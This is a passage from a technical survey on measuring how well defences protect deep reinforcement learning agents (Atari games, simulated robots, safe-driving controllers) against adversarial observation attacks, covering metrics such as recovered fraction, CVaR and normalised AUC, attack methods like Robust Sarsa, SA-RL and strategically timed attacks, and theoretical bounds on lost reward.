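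At the smaller budget, ε = 0.01, the retrained agent's entire gap comes from playing slightly worse even without an attack, so making it more resistant would gain nothing against this attack. The frame-prediction agent's gap comes from the attack itself. Which agent is better therefore depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker is active in a fraction *f* of episodes, the frame-prediction agent averages 32.0 − 11.1*f*, while the retrained agent averages 30.0 with or without attacks. The frame-prediction agent has the higher average when fewer than about 18% of episodes are attacked, despite its much lower recovered fraction.

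Small differences in reward can be noise. The frame-prediction agent averaged 32.6 under FGSM at ε = 0.01 and 32.0 with no attacker. The spreads over ten episodes were 1.7 and 1.5, respectively, so the attack almost certainly did not help the agent.

Mohan and colleagues did not report clean reward with their defence on. They attribute the remaining gap of 12.25 points on the highway to the attack, which stays active throughout. They may be right, but the defence could also cause some of the gap, because the averaged observation differs from the true one even when there is no attack.

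Researchers who retrain the policy often report only the second bracket, the difference between the new policy's reward with and without an attacker. A mediocre agent can score very well on this measure. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compared several training penalties on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. An agent trained with the RADIAL method earned 4,054 with no attack and 4,028 under the most damaging attack, a loss of 26. An agent trained with one of the paper's own methods went from 4,983 to 4,802, a loss of 181. The second agent lost about seven times as much but still earned 774 more under attack.

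Their methods set a tolerance, the largest share of clean reward that the agent may lose, and strengthen the training penalty whenever the estimated loss exceeds it. A stricter tolerance did not always increase the reward under attack. With one method on HalfCheetah, that reward was 4,680 at a tolerance of 20% and 888 at 10%.

### BARReL's rewards

Rewards and action counts have been published for the attention defence of Bykovets and colleagues on the same three games. All results in the table come from one network, with the cleaning step off or on. The undefended attacks used ε = 0.05, and the defended ones presumably did too. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten episodes, and the last column repeats the Reversed-TOP-1 rate at ε = 0.05.

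| Game | Clean reward, defence off | Reward under attack, defence off | Reward under attack, defence on | Share kept | Recovered fraction | Original action restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 96.8 ± 38.1 | 1.5 ± 0.9 | 6.3 ± 6.8 | 7% | 5% | 35.5% |
| MsPacman | 1,826 ± 47 | 253 ± 131 | 687 ± 242 | 38% | 28% | 22.4% |
| SpaceInvaders | 734.5 ± 276.8 | 42.0 ± 21.9 | 170.0 ± 107.5 | 23% | 18% | 2.6% |

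The defence recovered the least reward in the game where it restored the most actions. In SpaceInvaders, it restored almost no actions but still recovered nearly a fifth of the lost reward.

Bykovets and colleagues conclude instead that the improvements in reward "scale with the success rate of the defense". Their summary fits that conclusion, with gains of ×4.2 for Breakout, ×1.36 for MsPacman and ×1.02 for SpaceInvaders. These gains follow the same order as the restored actions because of two choices.

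A ratio can make a small gain in reward look large. In Breakout, the attacked agent scored 1.5 points, so multiplying its reward by 4.2 added fewer than five points and still left it 90.5 points short of its clean reward.

The second is the baseline, because the summary compares each defended agent with the best undefended one under attack, whatever its network. In Breakout, this was the same network with the cleaning step off. In MsPacman, an ordinary network without the attention module earned 504, and in SpaceInvaders, an ordinary network with adversarial training earned 166.5. If each defended agent is instead compared with its own network undefended, the ratios become 4.2, 2.7 and 4.0, and the games no longer rank in the same order as they do by restored actions.

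Someone choosing which agent to use can reasonably compare the defence with the best available alternative. On that comparison, the defence achieved almost nothing in SpaceInvaders, where it beat an adversarially trained network by 3.5 points. But the action counts compare one network with itself, so the reward comparison must do the same before we can check whether the two measures agree. If the plain network, with neither attention nor adversarial training, is the reference for both clean and attacked reward, the recovered fractions are 4%, 15% and 21%. Breakout again ranks last.

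With only ten episodes per game, the recovered fractions are uncertain. A standard 95% interval for the reward that the defence added in Breakout is about 0 to 10 points, or 0–10% of the reward lost to the attack. The corresponding ranges are roughly 16–39% for MsPacman and 7–30% for SpaceInvaders. All three percentage ranges treat the loss to the attack as exact. The recovered fraction is therefore clearly lower in Breakout than in MsPacman and probably lower than in SpaceInvaders, but the order of MsPacman and SpaceInvaders is uncertain.

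Even these ranges may be too narrow. In a DQN example, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes several kinds of 95% interval from ten runs, and four of them miss the average of 250 runs. Breakout's defended scores are a difficult case for such intervals. Their standard deviation is larger than their mean, and a score cannot fall below zero, so a few good games probably account for much of the average.

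Results from the three games show that restoring a higher share of actions does not necessarily regain a higher share of the reward. Three games at one budget cannot establish a general relationship in either direction. It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap the cleaning step itself causes, because there are no results for that step on unaltered frames.

### Floors, ceilings and negative rewards

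Pong scores run from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point. Under one of the universal perturbations at ε = 0.01, Tekgul and Marchal's agent averaged −19.8 with no defence and 0.4 with frame prediction. Its clean reward was 21, so it kept 2% of its clean reward and recovered 50% of its loss. It also lost only two games in ten. The 2% is misleading because zero is the middle of Pong's scale, where the two players are level. Measuring both rewards from the lowest possible score avoids the problem:

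$$\frac{0.4 - (-21)}{21 - (-21)} \approx 51\%$$

The recovered fraction needs no such correction, since adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged.

Once an undefended agent loses every point, its reward cannot fall any further, so it no longer shows how strong the attack is. A perfect score likewise does not show how much stronger an attack the defence could withstand. With stability training, the Pong agent scored a perfect 21.0 under all five attacks at ε = 0.01, but averaged between −14.6 and −21.0 at ε = 0.02. On Freeway, the same doubling of the attack budget lowered the retrained agent's reward by less than one point.

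The recovered fraction is unreliable when an attack does little damage, because its denominator, the reward lost to the attack, is then close to zero. One such ratio can dominate an average. Suppose clean reward is 100. At a small budget, the attack cuts reward to 99 and the defence lowers it further to 95, so the recovered fraction is −400%. At a large budget, the attack cuts reward to 20 and the defence brings it back to 84, so the fraction is 80%. The average is −160%, although the defence regained 64 points in one case and lost only 4 in the other. Dividing the net points regained by the total points lost to the attacks gives 60/81, or 74%. *ARB4WM* averages the ratios, so a few settings with weak attacks could distort its mean scores.

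*WMAttack* (2026), a method that searches for damaging attacks, avoids division by zero by adding 1 to the size of the clean reward:

$$D = \frac{R^{\text{clean}} - R^{\text{attack}}}{\left|R^{\text{clean}}\right| + 1}$$

This works well when rewards are in the hundreds, but when the reward is a success rate, an agent that falls from 1 to 0 scores only 0.5. *WMAttack* also records how often the attack changes the agent's action as a separate term, so a user can see when one measure is high and the other is low.

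### RoAd-RL: one number for five budgets

A defence that works at one attack budget ε may fail at another. The area under the curve of reward against ε gives a single score for the whole range of budgets. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) used such a score to compare defences on two tasks, landing a spacecraft in LunarLander and driving a car through traffic in Highway. The agents were a DQN, one trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and one trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions.

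Six agents, four attack settings (including no attack) and eight defence settings (including no defence) make 192 configurations. Each ran at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed, for a total of 115,200 episodes. The score divides the area under the curve by the area the undefended agent would have if its clean reward never fell:

$$\text{normalised AUC} = \frac{\int_0^{0.05} R(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{0.05 \times R^{\text{clean}}_{\text{off}}}$$

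This score is the average share of clean reward kept across budgets. For example, a hypothetical agent with rewards of 200, 190, 170, 120 and 40 at the five budgets scores about 0.61 when the points are joined with straight lines. Because the budgets are unevenly spaced, the rewards at the two largest get 65% of the weight and the reward at ε = 0 gets 5%.

*ARB4WM* computes a similar area but divides it by a fixed maximum, such as 1,000 points, instead of the agent's own clean reward. An agent that earns 859 with no attack then scores at most about 0.86, even if no attack affects it. The score therefore depends partly on how well the agent plays without an attack, whereas dividing by its clean reward measures only how much of that reward it keeps under attack.

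The table lists some of the RoAd-RL scores. Smoothing averages the last three observations, squeezing rounds each input to one of 16 levels, and clipping cuts off unusual values. The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Random noise | Squeezing | Clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.728 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
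| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| LunarLander PPO, PGD | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.884 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| Highway DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Highway PPO, any attack | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 1.003 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Several defences reduced reward more than the attacks did. On Highway, PGD did not lower the undefended SAC agent's reward, but smoothing cut it by nearly half and the detector by more than four fifths. Mohan and colleagues single out smoothing as consistently strong, which holds for the hardest LunarLander case but not for this agent. The recovered fraction would be meaningless here because the attack appeared to raise reward by 0.4%. The formula would divide one negative number by another and give a recovery of about 11,850% of the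 loss for smoothing.

The SAC agent may also appear immune partly because the attack on it was weaker. For agents with continuous actions, the benchmark limits the total change to the observation (the square root of the sum of squared changes) rather than the change to each input. A total change of 0.05 spread evenly over the 25 inputs of a Highway observation changes each by 0.01, whereas the attacker could change every input to the DQN by 0.05.

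A score above 1 means that an agent earned more reward under attack than without it. The LunarLander PPO agent was weak to begin with. Its best average over 200 training episodes was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for the DQN, and Mohan and colleagues describe it as playing near the level of a random agent. They suggest that small alterations acted as noise that occasionally improved its play, and they warn against calling this robustness. A low clean reward also exaggerates the effect of any change in reward. Losing 170 points gives an agent with a clean reward of 10 a score of −16, but gives an agent with a clean reward of 270 a score of about 0.37.

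The strangest result is the Highway PPO agent's score, which stayed at 1.000 under all three attacks and every printed defence, even though the detector ruined other agents' scores. The agent may take the same action whatever it observes, or a fault may have kept the altered observations from reaching it. Either would produce the same rewards as real robustness, but counting how often the agent takes each action would reveal a constant policy.

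RoAd-RL's listed metrics cover average reward, the worst episodes, safety violations and sensitivity to the budget, but not action agreement. The library's PyPI page, *RoAd-RL*, lists the same four families of metrics. Action agreement would be easy to add for agents with discrete actions, because the software already has the unaltered observation at every step.

The benchmark also has the data to split each gap into the reward lost to the defence itself and the reward lost to the attack. At ε = 0 the attacker cannot change anything, so those runs give clean reward with the defence on. The published table contains only the combined areas, which mix the two losses.

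### Few seeds

Changing the random seed during evaluation gives the same trained agent new episodes, while changing it during training produces a new agent. RoAd-RL's three seeds are evaluation seeds. With 600 episodes per configuration, its averages are fairly precise for the six agents it tested, but they cannot show whether a second PPO agent would also have been weak.

Retraining can change results considerably. Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then checked what a researcher with fewer runs would have concluded. Most published comparisons on that benchmark used three to five runs. When they adjusted one method's scores to make it 10% better than another, detecting the difference reliably from median scores took about 100 runs. A claim that one defence recovers 5% more reward than another needs similar care, especially since the recovered fraction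 combines the errors of three averages.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals and using the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the scores, which needs fewer runs to give a stable estimate. Andam and colleagues report interquartile means over 20 seeds and 50 episodes per seed for every attack, but give standard deviations instead of intervals. The interquartile mean can hide the damage from an attack because it discards the worst quarter of the scores. If a defended agent plays 80% of its episodes perfectly and crashes in the other 20%, its interquartile mean equals its clean reward. The ordinary mean and the share of failed episodes would both show the damage.

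## How the choice of attack changes the scores

Reward under attack depends on the attack as much as on the defence. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2020 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking forward without falling. The agent observes 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and the attacker may change each one by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale. The defended agents in the table get their defence from training, so it is always on.

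| Agent | Clean reward | Random noise | Critic-based attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended PPO | 4,619 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Adversarial training on half the steps | −11 | −11 | −11 | −11 | −12 |
| Stability training | 4,912 | 4,895 | 5,019 | 4,756 | 2,606 |

The undefended agent keeps 99% of its clean reward under the critic-based attack, which many earlier studies used, and so hardly seems to need a defence. It keeps only 20% under Robust Sarsa. The recovered fraction for stability training is 46% under Robust Sarsa and over 1,400% under the critic-based attack. The second figure is so high because the critic-based attack lowered the undefended agent's reward by only 30 points.

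The adversarially trained agent has almost no gap between its clean reward and its reward under any of the attacks, but only because its clean reward is already low, at about −11.

The critic-based attack is weak here because PPO's critic, a network that estimates future reward during training, rates states rather than actions. The attack alters the observation to lower that estimate, so it finds an observation that resembles a bad situation, such as a robot about to fall. The agent's reaction to that observation may be harmless in the true state. Some other training methods have a critic that rates actions, but the attack still fails if the critic is inaccurate.

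An attack's strength also varies between tasks. The maximal action difference attack is a search for the alteration that moves the agent's action furthest from the clean one. It reduced the undefended Walker2d agent's reward by 3%. On Humanoid, a more complex simulated robot, it reduced the undefended agent's reward by 78%, from 5,271 to 1,140.

### Attackers that learn

Robust Sarsa trains a new critic for the finished agent. The attacker lets the agent play, records what happens, and fits a network *Q* that estimates the future reward after each action. Its loss is

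$$L = \sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \left[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2$$

where *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, and *B*(*a*) is the set of actions very close to *a*. The first sum makes each estimate match the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The second penalises estimates that jump when the action barely changes, because such jumps would send the attack in useless directions. The attacker then searches within the budget for the altered observation ŝ that makes the agent choose the worst action for the true state *s*:

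$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$$

SA-RL, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), trains a second agent as the attacker. At each step, the attacker receives the true state and outputs a change to every number the victim observes. Its reward is the negative of the victim's. The victim no longer learns, so it is part of the attacker's environment. An optimal attacker therefore exists that lowers the victim's reward as far as the attack budget allows, but the trained network only approximates it.

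On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an undefended PPO agent earned a reward of 5,687 with no attacker, 268 under the Robust Sarsa attack and −872 under SA-RL, an attack that does not need the agent's weights. Robust Sarsa made the robot stop moving, while SA-RL made it walk the wrong way.

On Ant, SA-RL learns 111 outputs, one for each number the agent observes. PA-AD, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), learns only eight, which specify the harmful action to aim for. It then uses the victim's weights to calculate a change to the observation that pushes the agent towards that action. In that paper's tests, PA-AD was usually stronger than SA-RL and depended less on its training settings, but an attacker needs the victim's weights to use it.

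### Thousands of attackers for one agent

Training an attacker can fail, for example because of a poor learning rate, and the resulting weak attacker makes the victim look robust. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, therefore tested each agent against 2,328 attackers: 1,296 using PA-AD, 600 using SA-RL and 432 using Robust Sarsa. They cite earlier evaluations that used 30, 50 or 216 attackers.

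They also checked whether the same settings produce strong attackers against different defences. They ran 432 PA-AD settings against each of six defences and listed the strongest 5% (about 22) for each. They compared the lists using the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 that share four settings have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so an attacker tuned against one agent may be weak against another.

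Trying a few settings at random can also miss the strongest attacks. A sample of 30 random settings has about a 21% chance of missing all of the strongest 5%, and about a 74% chance of missing all of the strongest 1%. In a test with Robust Sarsa, random searches of up to 56 settings never found a stronger attack than the full grid, although larger searches came closer. Running the full set of attackers takes about 1,382 processor-hours per method and task, which is a good reason few researchers do it.

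The table shows the results for two of the three main tasks. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA train the agent alongside an SA-RL and a PA-AD attacker respectively, and Advis is the paper's own method. Each figure under attack is the agent's lowest reward against any attacker of that type.

| Training | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa / SA-RL / PA-AD | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, Robust Sarsa / SA-RL / PA-AD |
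|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training | 4,903 | 3,796 / 3,940 / 3,797 | 6,129 | 803 / 401 / 591 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 / 4,037 / 4,033 | 3,114 | 543 / 792 / 824 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 / 343 / 447 | 6,132 | 222 / 379 / 418 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 / 1,934 / 2,115 | 5,781 | 1,624 / 4,701 / 3,737 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 / −89 / 51 | 6,403 | 185 / 257 / 284 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 / 4,282 / 4,111 | 4,627 | 3,190 / 2,155 / 3,620 |

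WocaR-RL had the highest clean reward in both tasks and the lowest reward under attack. On HalfCheetah it fell from 5,666 to −89.

On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent kept 81% of its clean reward under SA-RL but only 28% under Robust Sarsa. SA-RL is optimal in theory, but it was the weakest of the three attacks against this agent. Across the three tasks and six methods, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest reward in 10 of 18 cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although more than half of the attackers used PA-AD.

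Andam and colleagues trained all the rival methods themselves. To isolate each method's contribution, they left out the stability penalty that earlier work had combined with methods such as WocaR-RL. In their companion paper, they put the penalty back and tested the agents against the same number of attackers. WocaR-RL's lowest reward rose from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d, above Advis on both tasks. The −89 is therefore a result for one component of WocaR-RL, not for the combined method.

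### Averaging over the worst attackers

An evaluator with thousands of results per agent has to decide how to combine them. Andam and colleagues plotted the rewards of five agents against 432 PA-AD attackers. The agent with the best mean and median earned almost nothing against some attackers, while a lower-ranked agent had no such failures.

They recommend the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average reward against the most damaging share α of attackers. If *R*<sub>(1)</sub> is the lowest reward, *R*<sub>(2)</sub> the next lowest and so on, then for *n* attackers

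$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha n$$

Suppose agent A earns 4,000 against 95 attackers and nothing against the other five, while agent B earns 3,500 against all 100.

| | Mean | Median | CVaR, α = 0.10 | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3,800 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |

The choice of α can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis beat stability training for α up to 0.02 and lost to it at higher values. A small α suits applications where even a rare failure is unacceptable.

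CVaR also depends on which attackers the evaluator includes. If the example includes 100 more attackers and agent A earns 4,000 against each of them, its CVaR at α = 0.05 rises from 0 to 2,000, because the worst 5% now includes five attackers that do no damage. The minimum stays at 0. Both measures can miss occasional failures, because each reward in the study is an interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes.

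### Attackers who know about the defence

Testing a defence with a well-tuned attack can still underestimate the danger if the attack targets the wrong network. Bykovets and colleagues tested their attention defence against an attacker who did not know about the cleaning step, and they left adaptive attacks to future work. Their reversal figures apply only to that attacker. The cleaning step is a multiplication, so an informed attacker could compute gradients through it and concentrate the changes in the regions the attention map keeps. The published results do not show how far the figures would then fall.

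Xiong and colleagues tested their detector and denoiser against attackers who knew about the defence and attackers who did not. Rewards varied widely even when the attacker was unaware of it. Their defended PPO agent on Ant earned 5,497 under an attack that steers the agent towards a planned sequence of harmful actions, but only 1,042 under one that uses estimated action values.

The adaptive attack targeted the denoiser and the policy together, as one network. It was also designed to keep the detector's reconstruction error small so that the detector would not raise an alarm. The largest drop was 28%, for an Ant agent trained with TD3, a method for continuous actions. Its reward fell from 3,516 to about 2,530. Measured from the undefended agent's reward of 603 under the ordinary attack, the recovered fraction fell from about 56% to 37%.

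In 23 of the 40 combinations of agent and attack, reward rose under the adaptive version of the attack, by as much as 63%. Xiong and colleagues point out that the detector and denoiser contain randomness and that fooling the detector and the policy at the same time is hard. This explains why the search often failed to find a stronger attack, but it does not make the defence stronger. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the worst-case reward cannot be higher than the reward under that attack. The lower of the two rewards is therefore the better estimate of the worst case for each combination, and a more thorough search, such as one that averages gradients over many random draws, might lower it further.

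### Weak attacks and action scores

Weak attacks also inflate top-1 agreement, because when an attack fails, the agent still takes the clean action and the step counts as a match. This may explain why the undefended agent's agreement rose from about 4% at ε = 0.1 to 15% at ε = 0.5 in Bykovets and colleagues' Breakout tests.

The reversed-attack rate excludes failed attacks, but it still depends on how far the successful ones shift the action scores. Suppose an attack changes the agent's action from RIGHT to LEFT, and a cleaning step raises the score of RIGHT by 0.2 relative to LEFT. If the attacker stops as soon as the action changes, LEFT may lead by only 0.05, and cleaning restores RIGHT. If the attacker uses the whole budget, LEFT may lead by 0.3, and cleaning fails. The same defence could therefore score 100% against one attacker and 0% against the other.

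A more basic problem is that the reversed-attack rate can leave out errors under adaptive attacks. It counts only attacks that change the undefended agent's action, whereas an adaptive attacker tries to change the defended agent's action. Suppose such an attacker alters 100 observations. With the defence off, the action changes on only 20 of them, and the defence restores 10 of those. On the other 80, the defence turns the clean action into a wrong one 50 times. The reversed-attack rate is 10/20, or 50%, and excludes those 50 errors. Top-1 agreement includes them and is 40/100, or 40%.

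In a fair comparison, each agent faces the attack that hurts it most, so the undefended and defended agents see different alterations. An evaluator can still compare their agreement scores, but it is unclear what it would mean for the defence to reverse an attack, because the defended agent never saw the alteration that fooled the undefended one.

Agreement and reward also require different attacks. On a fixed set of recorded states, the strongest attack on agreement only has to find an alteration that changes the action in each state separately. Minimising reward requires planning over many steps, so trained attackers are useful for it. An evaluator who reports both scores should therefore run both kinds of attack. The action certification rate does not depend on the choice of attack, because it covers every alteration within the budget.

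### Robots with safety limits

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked controllers that must earn reward while keeping a safety cost low. The cost is the number of steps on which a simulated car or drone breaks a rule, such as a speed limit. The attacker cannot inspect or query the controller and starts with 20 recordings of safe behaviour. It trains a substitute policy, a model of the environment and a score for unsafe states, using these recordings and its own practice in the same environment. It then runs PGD on these substitutes.

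Adversarial training looked effective when tested with random noise. On CarCircle, a driving task, noise with ε = 0.10 gave the undefended controller a cost of 48 per episode and the adversarially trained ones between 0.1 and 15. Under the real attack, the adversarially trained controllers had costs of 65 to 72, against 97 for the undefended one. On DroneRun, a flying task, the attack gave them costs of 108 to 259, worse than the undefended controller's 66. Random noise was also a weak test for a small physical robot car. It never drove the car off its track in five runs, while the attack did so in 17 of 19.

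Stability training protected the simulated controllers much better. The best version cut the safety cost to 0.8 on CarCircle and to zero on DroneRun, though the CarCircle figure rose to 7.5 when the attacker could use the controller's own gradients. It also lowered clean reward, which on DroneRun was 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended controller. Fan and colleagues excluded another version from the DroneRun comparison because its clean reward was close to zero. Some of the protection may come from caution. On CarRun, another driving task, controllers trained by a different method drove more slowly, received somewhat less clean reward and had no safety cost under attack at budgets up to 0.10.

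Measuring only reward under attack would have missed much of the danger. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the strongest attack raised the undefended controller's average cost from 0.01 to 11.93, while reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. Total cost can also mislead, because a crash ends the episode and no further cost is added. On DroneCircle, a flying task, raising the attack budget from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264. The share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, and total cost per episode fell at the larger budgets.

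## Why matching actions and keeping reward can come apart

Two defended agents can match the original policy equally often and still earn very different rewards, because some wrong actions don't reduce the reward and others lose the game. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved an exact formula connecting actions to reward while working out how much a training update could harm a policy. The same formula applies to an attack.

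### Adding up the cost of each wrong action

The formula is called the *performance difference lemma*. For an episode of *T* steps without discounting, a version that Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, also gives, it becomes

$$R^{\text{clean}}_{\text{off}} - R^{\text{attack}}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t^{\text{defended}})\Big)\right]$$

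*V*(*s*) is the reward the original policy would collect from state *s* onwards with no attacker and the defence off. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward under the same conditions if the agent first took action *a* and then followed the original policy. The difference, *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the reward lost by taking that action, and the total lost reward is the sum of these differences over all the states the defended agent visits. If the original policy always takes its top action, a matching action loses no reward.

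The proof uses a running total. At each step, the total is the reward the defended agent has already collected plus the reward the original policy would collect from there. It starts as the original policy's clean reward and ends as the reward the defended agent earned. A matching action leaves the total unchanged on average, and a wrong action lowers it by the reward that action loses.

Suppose the original policy would score 20 points in Breakout. The defended agent stands still once when the original policy would have moved right, but the ball is high and the original policy could still finish with 20 from there. Later the agent moves left just as the ball arrives on the right, and the total falls to 14. Every other action matches, so the second mismatch accounts for the whole six-point loss.

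The reward lost per episode is therefore the average number of mismatches multiplied by the average reward lost per mismatch. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an agent with 99% top-1 agreement makes 10 mismatches and loses 50 points if each one reduces the reward by 5. An agent with 60% agreement makes 400 mismatches but loses only 4 points if each one reduces the reward by 0.01. A difference in the average loss per mismatch could also explain why Bykovets and colleagues' defence restored the most actions in Breakout but recovered the least reward there.

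The sum still holds if the attack continues. *Q* assumes undisturbed play afterwards, but any later mistake has its own term. A term can also be negative, because a different action may earn more reward in a state where the original policy plays badly. Top-1 agreement still counts that action as an error.

### Small error rates in long episodes

The states in the lemma are the ones the defended agent visits under attack. An evaluator who measures agreement on recordings of the original policy uses different states and can miss most of the damage.

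Researchers in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions, have studied this problem in detail. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound until the extra cost grows with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

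$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 e$$

where *J* is the total cost of an episode, each step costs between 0 and 1, and *e* is the share of the expert's states in which the learner picks a different action. For a defence, the original policy is the expert and the defended agent is the learner.

*T* is squared because the learner has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can take it to unfamiliar states where it may go wrong on every remaining step. With 1,000 steps and 99.9% agreement, *T*²*e* is 1,000, which is already the largest possible loss of reward. Agreement of 99.9% on the original policy's states therefore guarantees nothing about reward in a game that long.

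This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point out that some problems reach it. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The learner is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. In use, it gets its own previous prediction instead, so one error leads to more. Over 100 items, their formula for this example gives about 29 expected mistakes instead of one.

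Measuring errors in the states the learner itself visits gives a better guarantee:

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T e$$

Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If *u* is 3, an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps adds at most 3 to the cost. The guarantee is strong only when mistakes are recoverable. In a driving task where one wrong turn ends in a crash, *u* can be as large as all the reward the agent could still have earned, and the bound again grows with the square of the number of steps.

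### A general bound on lost reward

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound for attacks on observations. It uses the total variation distance, which measures how far an alteration shifts the policy's action probabilities:

$$\max_s\left[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le \alpha \,\max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

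In this bound, *V* is the policy's expected discounted reward with no attacker, and *Ṽ* is its expected discounted reward under the strongest attack within the budget. *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest absolute reward the agent can receive in one step.

At γ = 0.99, the constant α is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.0001) × *R*<sub>max</sub>, or 19,802 *R*<sub>max</sub>. An agent that receives the largest reward on every step collects 100 *R*<sub>max</sub> after discounting, and one that always receives the largest penalty collects −100 *R*<sub>max</sub>, so the discounted rewards of two policies can differ by at most 200 *R*<sub>max</sub>. The bound is therefore informative only if the total variation stays below 200/19,802, or about 0.01.

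That condition is hard to meet. For a driving policy whose steering angle follows a bell curve with a spread of 2 degrees, the bound allows any loss, however large, once an alteration shifts the average angle by more than about 0.05 degrees. For a policy that always takes its top action, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is uninformative if an attacker can change the action in even one state, including a state the agent never visits.

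The constant is so large for the same reason that imitation errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. At γ = 0.99, rewards count for roughly 100 steps. The bound allows for a mistake at each of those steps, and for each mistake to reduce reward over another 100.

The lemma gives a much tighter bound when wrong actions are known to do little harm. If the best and worst actions in every state differ in value by at most *u*, the loss is at most *u* × *D*<sub>TV</sub>/(1 − γ), where *D*<sub>TV</sub> is the largest distance. With *u* equal to *R*<sub>max</sub>, a distance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 10 times *R*<sub>max</sub>, while the general bound allows 1,980 times. The general bound is a good reason to train policies whose probabilities stay stable, which is how Zhang and colleagues use it, but it gives a poor estimate of how much reward an attack will remove.

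### High agreement and low reward

A *critical state* is one in which a wrong action loses much of the episode's reward. An attacker who can recognise these states needs to change very few actions to greatly reduce the reward.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an example from Pong. When the attacker altered a frame with the ball far from the paddle, there was no effect on the reward. When the attacker altered a frame with the ball approaching, the agent moved down instead of up and missed it. Their *strategically timed attack* chooses its moments by how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

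$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$$

The attacker alters the observation only when *c* is at or above a threshold, and then tries to make the agent take its least preferred action. In the earlier Breakout example, the softmax probabilities on the clean frame ranged from 0.14 to 0.42, so *c* was 0.28. If all four actions were equally likely, *c* would be 0.

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five Atari games without the defence. On average, attacking 25% of steps reduced the reward as much as attacking every step. Since the agent takes its clean action whenever the attacker doesn't alter the frame, its top-1 agreement was at least about 75% on average.

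A strong preference is only a rough sign of a critical state, because it looks no further than the current decision. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a *critical point attack* that looks ahead:

1. The attacker trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. At each step, the attacker predicts where the agent will be a few steps later if nobody interferes.
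3. The attacker repeats the prediction for every sequence of wrong actions that the attack could cause over the next one or more steps.
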